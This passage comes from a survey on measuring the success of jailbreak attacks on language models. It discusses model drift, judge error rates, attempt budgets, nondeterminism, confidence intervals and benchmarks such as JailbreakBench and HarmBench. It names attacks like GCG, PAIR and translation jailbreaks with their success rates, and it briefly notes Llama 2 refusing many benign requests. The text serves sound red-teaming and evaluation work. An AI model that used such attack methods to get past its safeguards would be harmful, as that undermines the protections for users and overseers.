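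Changes in serving configuration are the hardest to notice because the provider may treat them as routine maintenance. The quantisation results in the previous section suggest how large the effect of such a change can be, although those models were small and the provider of a large model would probably avoid such heavy rounding.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changing behaviour, is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A widely shared jailbreak prompt got GPT-4 to answer 78% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 100% to 96%. A team that tried the prompt on GPT-4 that summer and got 31% would not have refuted the March result, because it would have tested a different version.

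The study compared two dated snapshots, so it measured the change that users of the undated name would have seen, not a change within a fixed snapshot. It also found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. The model's behaviour had changed, but the fall was a poor measure of its programming ability. An attack study can mismeasure success in the same way if its judge expects responses in a particular format.

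A later failure to repeat an attack may only mean that the developer has patched it. Researchers often report their attacks to the developer in the hope of a fix. But they can also blame a patch when the original result was never sound. To tell the two cases apart, a second team needs evidence that the target changed, or evidence recorded at the time showing that the attack worked.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

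Asking a chatbot which model it is proves little, because the answer may come from its training data or system prompt. The model name an API returns is better evidence, but it is only the provider's label. A statistical test compares the responses themselves.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes such a test. It is meant for cases where a company serves an open-weight model and may have quantised, watermarked or fine-tuned it without telling customers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two different responses to one prompt do not show that the models differ. The test therefore checks whether two collections of responses could have come from the same probability distribution.

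1. Choose a set of prompts. Send each one several times to the API under test, and several times to a trusted copy of the model with the same settings.
2. Measure the similarity k of every pair of responses to the same prompt. The simplest measure that worked well counts the positions at which the two texts match.
3. Combine these similarities into a distance between the collections, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

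   MMD² = average k within the API's responses + average k within the reference responses − 2 × average k between the two

4. Find out how large a distance chance alone would produce. One way is to pool the responses, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance, many times over. If very few random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

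Suppose that two responses from the API match at 20 positions on average, two reference responses match at 22, and an API response matches a reference response at 15. Then MMD² = 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If all three averages had been 20, the distance would have been zero. If only three of 1,000 random splits reach 12, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists, so the test would miss the median alteration about 23% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 served a different distribution from the weights that Meta had released. At the usual 5% error rate, one or two of 31 faithful endpoints would fail by chance,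 so 11 is far more than chance would be expected to produce. The result does not show that the providers were dishonest, since differences in numerical precision or software can also change the distribution.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a proprietary model, so the reference has to be a set of responses collected earlier from the same endpoint. Nobody can collect them once the model has changed or been withdrawn. Authors who want others to use the test should therefore save a reference sample on the day of the attack. Twenty-five prompts with ten responses each would take 250 requests, a small addition to most attack experiments.

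The choice of prompts limits what the test can detect. Questions about geography will not trigger a filter for weapons requests, so a test using only those questions would miss a change in that filter. Attack researchers need one set of ordinary prompts and another set similar to the attack prompts. If responses change only for the second set, a changed filter is a likely explanation, though retraining the model on refusals could produce the same pattern. A detectable difference may also have no effect on the attack, so the test can't replace measuring the ASR again.

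In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song examined providers that try to avoid detection, including by serving quantised models or sending only some requests to a cheaper substitute. They found that tests based on text alone work poorly against subtle or adaptive substitution. Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, give stronger evidence, but many APIs do not return them. They also discuss secure hardware that could certify which model is running, but this would need the provider's cooperation.

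Where log probabilities are available, testing for model changes can be cheap enough to repeat regularly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) requests a single token at a time and compares average log probabilities over time. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. This sensitivity helps to date a change, but most changes that small would not affect an attack.

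### What authors can preserve

Archiving a model's responses is the easiest way to keep a result checkable. For example, Stanford's HELM project, which evaluates language models, hosts files of the requests, responses and individual scores from a safety test of `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` (Stanford, 2024). The files date from 10 and 11 September 2024, days before the model's listed shutdown. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs and logs from the same model.

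Readers can still rescore such an archive when the target and the original judge model are no longer available. They cannot use it to find out how the target would have responded to a new prompt. The archive also does not prove that the responses are genuine or complete, because authors could edit a file or leave out failures. Depositing a hash of the file with an independent repository would prove that the file existed by a certain date, but not that the provider's model generated the responses.

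If researchers test an attack on an open-weight model as well as a hosted one, other teams can repeat the open-weight test for as long as someone keeps the weights and the software. The test also serves as a control. If the attack later fails on the hosted model but still reaches its original success rate on the open-weight one, the attack code is unlikely to be broken, and a change in the hosted model is a more plausible explanation. But success on Llama 2 does not confirm a rate reported for GPT-4, and some attacks depend on features that only the hosted product has. The open-weight test has to be part of the original study, because a test added years later cannot be compared with an earlier rate.

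Authors could narrow down when a result stopped holding by running the attack at submission, after notifying the developer and again before publication, using the same prompts and settings each time. A sharp fall in the success rate soon after notification would suggest a patch, but would not establish the cause. No further measurements are possible once the model is withdrawn. Small changes between runs may also be due to chance. If two runs of 100 independent cases both have a true success rate of 50%, their measured rates can easily differ by up to 14 percentage points.

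Access to the retired model would be the most direct remedy, since a second team could rerun the attack and try new variants. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but this does not give outside researchers access. Anthropic said it was exploring keeping selected models available after retirement, and it now says only that it hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

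The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat website and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant these requests liberally, but does not commit to similar access for every later model. A separate Anthropic programme offers safety researchers free credits for its standard models, but no access to nonpublic ones. OpenAI's customers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model is shut down, but few academic groups could probably afford it.

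Preserved weights are still useful because Anthropic or an approved outside team could use them to rerun an old attack. A faithful rerun would also need the filters, system prompt and serving software that were part of the original target. Without them, a successful rerun would show that the model itself was vulnerable, but a failed one could be due to the missing parts.

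## Specifying how success is measured

Two teams can run the same attack on the same pinned model and still report very different success rates if they measure success differently. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests. For one attack, which involves translation, a keyword search for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successful (96.0%), while a language model that scored responses against written criteria counted 4 (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

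The choice of test cases, the response length, the number of attempts, the stopping rule and the decoding settings can also change the success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Both figures may be accurate, but the difference between them is weak evidence about which treatment works better.

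### Test cases and response length

Most jailbreak test sets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). Researchers often run a subset, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, and many do not explain how they chose it.

The choice of test cases can change the measured success rate of the same attack on the same model. For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) wrote 55 of the 100 test cases and took the rest from older collections. An attack called PAIR succeeded against the Vicuna model in 69% of all cases, but the rate was 58% for the new cases and 83% for the 18 from a collection called AdvBench. Chao and colleagues think the mix of topics probably explains such differences.

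Response length matters because a judge can score only the text it receives. JailbreakBench limits the target to 150 tokens, or roughly 110 English words. A response that opens with a long disclaimer may become harmful only after that point, and one that opens with "Sure" may never become harmful. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the complete response, since that is what a real user would see. A short limit saves compute and can be reasonable, but authors need to state the limit and how much of the response the judge read.

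### How judge errors change the rate

A judge's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it counts as successes, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful responses that it misses.

Chao and colleagues measured both rates for six judges on 300 labelled items. Three experts labelled 200 responses to jailbreak prompts. They agreed about 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the correct label. The other 100 items were benign examples that superficially resemble harmful ones.

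| Judge | Agreement with experts | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (keyword matching) | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

If p is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

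observed rate = (1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The first term counts the real successes that the judge recognises, and the second counts the failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose that an attack really succeeds in 30% of cases:

- Rule-based judge: 0.909 × 0.30 + 0.642 × 0.70 = 0.722
- Llama-3-70B: 0.945 × 0.30 + 0.116 × 0.70 = 0.365

One paper would report a success rate of about 72% and the other about 36%, even though the responses are identical. At these error rates, the rule-based judge would give a success rate of 64% even for an attack that never worked.

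### Correcting an observed rate

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can turn the formula round:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. The correction gives 30% for both of the observed rates above.

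The correction fails if the FPR and FNR add up to 100%, because the judge is then no better than chance and the denominator, known as Youden's J, is zero. A small J magnifies every error in the observed rate, and J is 0.83 for Llama-3-70B but 0.27 for the rule-based judge. With 100 test cases and error rates estimated from 300 labelled items, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% ± 12 percentage points for Llama-3-70B. For the rule-based judge it gives 30% ± 38 points, which is almost useless.

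The correction also fails when the judge's error rates were measured on a different kind of response. When Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against Llama 2, Llama-3-70B judged none of the 100 attempts successful. The formula would change this 0% success rate to −14%. A judge with an FPR of 11.6% should have wrongly labelled about 12 of those responses as successes, so its FPR on them must have been much lower, probably because many were plain refusals. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can still work when the mix of responses changes, but only if the judge's two error rates stay the same. To be safe, authors should estimate those rates from a random sample of the responses they want to score.

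Comparisons between models are even less reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on exam answers, where the correct label is known. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on only one of them could make the worse model look better, with apparently high confidence. In simulations, this shared correction was sometimes less accurate than no correction. The experiment did not involve attacks, but attack papers routinely apply one judge to many models.

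### How reliable judges are under attack

The 90% agreement that Chao and colleagues measured may not carry over to new attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gathered human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five attacks. An automatic judge had classed all of them as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did slightly better than chance on average.

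How the two studies selected responses probably explains much of the gap between them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that one judge had already marked as successful attacks, so it left out the obvious refusals that almost any judge gets right. Its accuracy figures therefore describe doubtful cases, not all responses. But false positives among those cases inflate an ASR. When the study multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of these marked responses that people confirmed, the attack that had looked strongest in one comparison became the weakest. This simpler correction removes false positives but does not restore successes that the judge missed.

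Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were still wrong. Authors also can't assume that one judge is always stricter than another. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a fine-tuned classifier gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7% and the DeepInception attack 0%, while the judge with written criteria gave them 2.7% and 37.3%.

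Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.27 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. For some attacks, the success rate differed by as much as 25 percentage points depending on the judge. The size of the gap varied from attack to attack and from model to model, so the choice of judge can also change how attacks rank.

Such errors can change a paper's conclusion. Beyer and colleagues re-examined OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. When an automatic judge scored the responses, o1 resisted 87.5% of the prompts and Claude 78.9%, by their reading of OpenAI's chart. If the models were equally robust, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a gap that would arise by chance about 38% of the time. OpenAI's wider conclusion also rested on larger internal tests,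 which Beyer and colleagues did not dispute.

They recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check the judge's verdicts by hand on a small sample, such as 100 responses. This takes about an afternoon and would have exposed the problem with the translation attack immediately.

### Pinning the judge

A judge that runs on a hosted model can change in the same ways as a hosted target. If an update raises the judge's FPR from 10% to 20%, the reported ASR for an attack with a true success rate of 30% rises by seven percentage points, even though the target has not changed. A team that reran the attack might conclude that the target had become less safe.

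Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B over GPT-4 as their judge for this reason. The two were about equally accurate, but GPT-4 was expensive and "subject to change", whereas Llama-3-70B is open-weight. Researchers who use a hosted judge should record it as carefully as the target model and save its full output for each response.

Papers need to state the judge's prompt as well as its model. When Chao and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B the prompt they had used with GPT-4, it often refused to act as a judge, so they wrote a new one. If the judge returns a score, papers also need to state the threshold for success. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox, comes with judges that warn users when their settings differ from the published version.

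Authors should also disclose whether the attack had access to the judge. An attack that searches for high-scoring responses may exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the target's weaknesses. JailbreakBench bars submitters from using its judge during the attack.

### Attempts and stopping rules

Attackers who fail can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

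1 − (1 − q)^K

With q = 5% and K = 50, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A paper could truthfully report a success rate of either 5% or 92% for the same attack on the same model, depending on how many attempts it allows.

Readers cannot reliably use the success rate for one number of attempts to work out the rate for another, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. In all three situations below, the success rate on the first attempt is 5%.

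| Chance of success per attempt | ASR after 1 attempt | ASR after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every case | 5% | 92% |
| 10% for half the cases, zero for the rest | 5% | 50% |
| 100% for one case in 20, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request as having its own unknown probability of success. A formula that assumes independent attempts is not valid for attacks that learn from each failure. Reporting the measured attack success rate at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 50 attempts, avoids assuming that all requests have the same probability of success or that attempts are independent.

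Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed in 39% of cases after 50 attempts. Beyer and colleagues advise checking successes by hand, particularly for attacks that make many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparent successes per case instead of stopping at the first.

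A harmful request can succeed without a jailbreak if it is repeated enough times. In their main benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak and found no successes with either the keyword search or the judge with written criteria. When they collected 100 responses to each request, the success rate rose to 100% with the keyword search and 50% with the judge. The 100% is certainly too high, because some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant.

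Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. In the original set-up used by Nguyen and colleagues, a rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per case from Vicuna, while DeepInception could draw only one. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 points when both could draw at most five responses. The second set-up also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the budget may not account for the whole reversal.

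Attempts also differ in the resources they use. Chao and colleagues list an 80% success rate against Vicuna for the GCG attack and 69% for PAIR, but GCG used about 256,000 queries per case and PAIR an average of 34. Beyer and colleagues suggest fixing either the budget or the success rate before comparing attacks. The fairest measure of budget depends on the threat model. Queries matter most when a provider might notice a flood of requests, while computing time matters more to someone who attacks a model on their own machine.

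The stopping rule determines how many of the permitted attempts take place. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) covers only 15 conversations but states its rule in full. Three judges scored each response from 1 to 5. A conversation ended when their median score reached 4, when the model writing the attacks refused twice in a row, or after ten rounds. The attacking model refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. No attack reached Gemini in those rounds, which made it look more resistant than it was. Papers should state how they count such refusals.

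Finally, authors must say how they combine the results of repeated attempts on each case. Most count a case as a success if any attempt works, which suits an attacker who needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a case only if every attempt works, which measures how reliable an attack is. Over ten attempts, a prompt that works 90% of the time will almost certainly meet the first criterion but has only a 35% chance of meeting the second.

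### Decoding settings and temperature zero

To make results repeatable, many attack papers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Ordinary users, however, usually receive responses with some randomness. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model can look safe at temperature zero and still produce harmful responses fairly often in normal use. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, on 100 harmful prompts, temperature had little effect on the average success rate of a single attempt except at the highest settings. It had a large effect on individual prompts, whose chances of success became much more varied. A higher temperature can therefore make repeated attempts more likely to succeed even when the average success rate of a single attempt barely changes.

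Other settings can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat template, numerical precision and rules for which tokens the attack could use. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical responses. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same harmless question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

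The cause is a chain of small effects:

1. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.
2. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.
3. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control.
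4. When two tokens have almost the same score, the tiny difference can change which one comes first. Every later token then follows from a different text.

The researchers rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses became identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a similar mode to SGLang, a widely used inference engine. Researchers who run an open-weight model can turn on such a mode themselves, but users of a hosted model depend on the provider to do so.

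The judge's decision often stays the same when the wording of a response changes. When Chao and colleagues compared models on a commercial service with the same models run locally at temperature zero, success rates differed by at most one to three percentage points. Software faults can cause larger differences in the text. *AdversariaLLM* reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a standard method of processing prompts in batches gave the same response as processing them one at a time in only 19% of cases. A corrected method raised this to 71%. A team repeating an experiment should therefore aim to match the success rate within a stated margin rather than reproduce the exact responses.

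### Putting an interval around the rate

That margin depends partly on the number of test cases. PAIR succeeded in 34 of 100 cases against GPT-4 in JailbreakBench. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it still works for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate r in n cases, with z = 1.96, it is

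[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With r = 0.34 and n = 100, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.359 ± 0.095) / 1.038, or 25.5% to 43.7%. A second team that measured 28% or 42% would have little reason to doubt the original result.

The interval is especially useful when no attack succeeds. Zero successes in 100 cases are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.7%, which could matter a great deal for a model with millions of users. The four successes in Owiredu-Ashley's 15 conversations give an interval of about 11% to 52%.

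This calculation accounts only for chance in which cases the test includes. It ignores judge errors and assumes that the cases resemble a random sample of the requests the paper makes claims about. Ten attempts on each of 100 cases are not 1,000 independent observations, because attempts on an easy case tend to succeed together. Researchers usually account for this by resampling whole cases, with all their attempts, when estimating the uncertainty.

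Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets have advantages, since some attacks need hundreds of thousands of calculations per prompt and a large effect will show up with only 50 test cases. Reporting an interval for the measured effect lets readers decide whether the effect is large enough.

### Comparing two runs on the same cases

Researchers often run two attacks, or two versions of a model, on the same 100 requests. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap discards information, because some requests are hard for both attacks and others are easy for both. A paired test uses only the requests where the results differ.

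Suppose attack A succeeds in 34 cases and attack B in 44. A test that treats the two sets of results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, gives a p-value that depends on how many cases both attacks succeed in.

| | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | Paired p-value |
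|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same cases | 32 | 2 | 12 | 54 | 0.013 |
| Mostly different cases | 14 | 20 | 30 | 36 | 0.20 |

If the attacks were equally good, each case on which they differ would be as likely to favour A as B. A split of 12 to 2 would be surprising, like 12 heads in 14 coin tosses, but a split of 30 to 20 would not. The totals are the same in both rows, so readers can't run this test unless the authors publish the result for every case. Beyer and colleagues had only totals, which they had taken from a chart by counting pixels, so they had to treat o1 and Claude as separate samples although both models had answered the same prompts.

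### A minimum reporting list

A paper that reports an attack success rate should state at least the following:

- the identifier of every test case, where the cases came from, and how the authors selected or excluded any
- what counts as a success, in words
- the judge's exact version, full prompt, settings and threshold, and whether the attack had access to it
- how many of the attack's own responses people checked, how the authors sampled them, and the resulting FPR and FNR
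- the maximum response length, and how much of each response the judge read
- the maximum number of attempts per case, the queries and computing time used, and whether one success or several were needed
- the stopping rule, and the treatment of errors, blocked requests and refusals by an attacking model or judge
- the decoding settings, the number of repeated runs, and whether the inference software was in a deterministic mode
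- the number of successes and cases behind each percentage, with a confidence interval and the method used to calculate it
- the judge's decision on every attempt, and a paired test for any comparison on the same cases

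## Running attacks in shared evaluation frameworks

A team can make every choice on that list itself or take most of them from an evaluation framework, which is software that loads the test cases and the target model, applies the chat template, runs the attack, scores the responses and saves a log. Two teams that use the same version of a framework avoid many accidental differences between their experiments. Such differences used to be normal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists ten earlier papers on automated attacks and counts nine different evaluation set-ups among them.

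A researcher using a shared framework still has to choose the threat model, the targets, the attack's settings and the number of attempts. The test cases may also not resemble the requests that the paper makes claims about.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who attack image classifiers got a standard test several years earlier, when Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune, and an image counts towards a defence's accuracy only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four. This made it harder to overstate a defence's robustness by testing it with a weak or badly tuned attack.

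RobustBench, a public leaderboard from Croce and others, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and offers many of the trained models for download. It excludes some kinds of defence, such as those that use randomness, because a standard attack can fail against them even when they aren't robust. If someone later breaks a listed defence with an attack designed for it, the leaderboard can show the lower accuracy beside the AutoAttack result.

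### JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench applied the same idea to language models, and its website reuses RobustBench's code. The data set contains 100 harmful behaviours, ten in each of ten categories (such as fraud, malware and privacy) drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues paired each behaviour with a benign request on the same topic. For example, they paired setting up a fake charity with a request for information about businesses that have misused charitable donations.

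The benign requests are needed because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%. With no defence added, Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama 2 more than 60%. Some of these requests are borderline, but Llama 2's resistance to several attacks may be partly due to a general tendency to refuse requests. The organisers set a lenient limit, flagging any model or defence that refuses more than 90% of the benign requests.

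A public repository stores the prompts, the target's responses and the judge's labels for each submitted attack, along with the attack's settings, success rate and number of queries. Anyone can load these files with a line of Python and rescore the old responses. The repository still holds some prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a crowd-sourced website that has gone offline.

The software fixes the system prompts and chat templates, holds the temperature at zero and limits responses to 150 tokens. It supports the four targets named earlier and uses the open-weight judge described in the previous section.

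People who submit an attack have to follow these rules:

- include the jailbreak prompts themselves, and preferably some for Vicuna and Llama 2, so that others can compare the attack with earlier ones
- state the threat model (black-box, white-box or transferred from another model) and the attack's settings
- leave the target's system prompt unchanged, and do not write the opening of its response
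- do not use the benchmark's judge while developing the attack

The software records the evaluation date and whether the model ran locally or on a commercial service. The organisers can inspect submissions by hand and flag any with many false positives. The rules require teams to submit their prompts but not the program that found them. A second team can therefore confirm that the prompts work but may be unable to produce new ones.

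Fixing the target model's version did not keep every result stable. Chao and colleagues write that GCG's success rate against the GPT models dropped to about 5% after they released the prompts, and they suspect that safety patches caused the drop. Their main results list 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4% for GPT-4, so it is unclear which figure the 5% replaces. If OpenAI did change how a dated snapshot behaved, it may have done so by changing a filter around the model.

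It is also unclear whether anyone still maintains the benchmark. The JailbreakBench site has an open call for new attacks and defences but shows no date of last update. Chao and colleagues planned to add models and periodically retest hosted ones, yet the four original targets all date from 2023 or January 2024. Stanford's AIMS lab has preserved their responses and judge decisions item by item, and its database marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that scores no longer distinguish between systems. Anyone planning a submission should first check the dates of the latest commits.

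### HarmBench

HarmBench is larger and includes the attacks themselves. Its first release included a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Of its 510 harmful behaviours, 200 are ordinary text requests, 100 are requests for copyrighted material, 100 come with a supporting text and 110 with an image. Results on the two benchmarks are not fully independent, because 27 of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours come from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it.

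Mazeika and colleagues reserve 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing. They forbid users to tune an attack or defence on the test behaviours, or on others with the same meaning. They also check judges on three kinds of response: one that refuses and then complies, a random harmless paragraph, and a harmful answer to some other request. Many earlier classifiers handled these badly. For copyright cases, a program checks whether the response reproduces the protected text.

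HarmBench limits the target model's responses to 512 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length after finding that changing it could shift the success rate by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases. JailbreakBench limits responses to 150 tokens, so success rates from the two frameworks are not directly comparable.

The first release of HarmBench did not include the jailbreak prompts. Mazeika and colleagues added them on 26 February 2024 through Zenodo, a research archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier. Chao and colleagues, who had written that HarmBench offered no such prompts, then corrected their paper.

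Published papers can give different sizes for even a well-known data set. *AdversariaLLM* describes HarmBench as 520 prompts in six categories, while Mazeika and colleagues count 510 in seven. Authors can avoid this confusion by publishing the identifiers of the cases they ran and the commit those cases came from.

### The faults that AdversariaLLM corrects

AdversariaLLM is a toolbox for attacking open-weight models. It includes 12 attacks, and its companion library, JudgeZoo, supplies 13 judges that researchers can also use separately. The AdversariaLLM paper documents several faults in existing tools, some of which considerably change the measured success rate.

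One fault in older tools was that they could count an attack as successful even when nobody could send its input to a hosted model. GCG and similar attacks search through sequences of tokens, but users of a hosted model can send only text. Some token sequences cannot come from any text, because the tokenizer would merge two neighbouring tokens into one. Older tools checked for this problem only within the attacker's part of the input, so they missed merges at the boundary with the surrounding text.

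The developers checked 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. Their filter rejected 56.4%, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG, a widely used implementation. The average gap is small, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed nanoGCG's filter could not be sent.

Together with fixes to spacing and end-of-turn markers, these corrections raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. The paper does not specify whether this means percentage points. It does not separate the effect of each correction, and a stricter filter on its own could well lower the rate. A team that compares its new attack in the corrected toolbox with a GCG figure from an older paper is therefore comparing the software as well as the attacks.

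AdversariaLLM's developers also found model files on Hugging Face with incomplete end-of-turn markers, chat templates that differed from the model developer's own, or context lengths that cut long inputs in the wrong place. AdversariaLLM replaces these with corrected versions and makes users choose the numerical precision explicitly.

The batching fault mentioned in the previous section affects prompts of different lengths that the software processes together. The table shows how many tokens in the batched responses, on average, matched the same model's response to each prompt alone.

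| Model | Standard batching | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 23.05 | 40.95 |
| Zephyr 7B R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 |
| Phi-3-mini | 54.50 | 45.55 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.70 | 30.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.30 | 52.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.50 | 52.85 |

The new method helped five models and made Phi-3-mini slightly worse. The paper reports a gain of a factor of 2.12, but its averages of 22.1 and 55.6 tokens give about 2.5. Much of this gain comes from Zephyr, where standard batching went wrong almost immediately. Without Zephyr, the factor is about 1.7.

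AdversariaLLM saves an unusually complete record of each attack. For every step, the result file contains the exact tokens sent to the model, the responses, each judge's score and the time taken. The saved tokens show changes that a configuration file would not record. For example, some chat templates insert the current date, so the same script sends different inputs on different days. The file also records the computation used to find a prompt separately from that used to sample responses to it, which makes attacks with different strategies easier to compare.

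A rerun on different hardware may still give slightly different results. The toolbox focuses on open-weight models. It does not yet directly support defences that work outside the model, such as SmoothLLM, which JailbreakBench includes.

### Inspect

The UK government's AI Security Institute publishes *Inspect*, a general framework for evaluating language models rather than a jailbreak benchmark. Researchers supply the test cases, the attack and the scoring method, or install packages that contain them, and Inspect runs and logs the evaluation. This setup suits attacks on agents (models that use tools), which JailbreakBench was not designed to test.

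According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation page *Log Files*, the log stores the configuration, the overall results and, for every test case, the input, output and score. By default, it keeps the raw exchange with the model provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. Attack researchers should switch on full logging, because the raw responses may show which model answered or whether a filter intervened.

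Inspect can resume an interrupted run by reusing the cases it had already completed. This saves money, but if the target is a hosted model, the final log may combine responses from before and after a change to the model.

People often correct scores after a run, for example when they find a bug in the judge. Inspect's editing function keeps the original score, every later score, and the author and reason for each change. Another function records changes to the settings during a run. Neither protects against edits made to the log file by other means, so authors still need to deposit a hash of it.

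Inspect has one command that exports a run's configuration from its log and another that starts a new run from that file. This makes it the easiest of these frameworks for repeating somebody else's run, provided that the person repeating it also has the task's code, the right software version and access to the target. Inspect's default log format changed at version 0.3.46, and version 0.3.206 introduced more compact log storage that some older analysis tools cannot read. Converting the final log to plain JSON before archiving it is a sensible precaution.

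### Rerunning an old result

The code for all four frameworks is public, but a link to a project's front page does not show which version was used. JailbreakBench keeps its software, test cases and archived attacks in three repositories, so a complete citation must give a commit for each.

| Framework | What it fixes | What it keeps | What a stranger can rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Test cases, four targets, judge, response length | Prompts, responses, labels, attack settings, dates | The saved prompts on Vicuna and Llama 2. Responses from the withdrawn OpenAI targets allow only rescoring |
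| HarmBench | Test cases and their split, attacks, judges, response length | Jailbreak prompts in a permanent archive | Attacks and saved prompts on open-weight targets |
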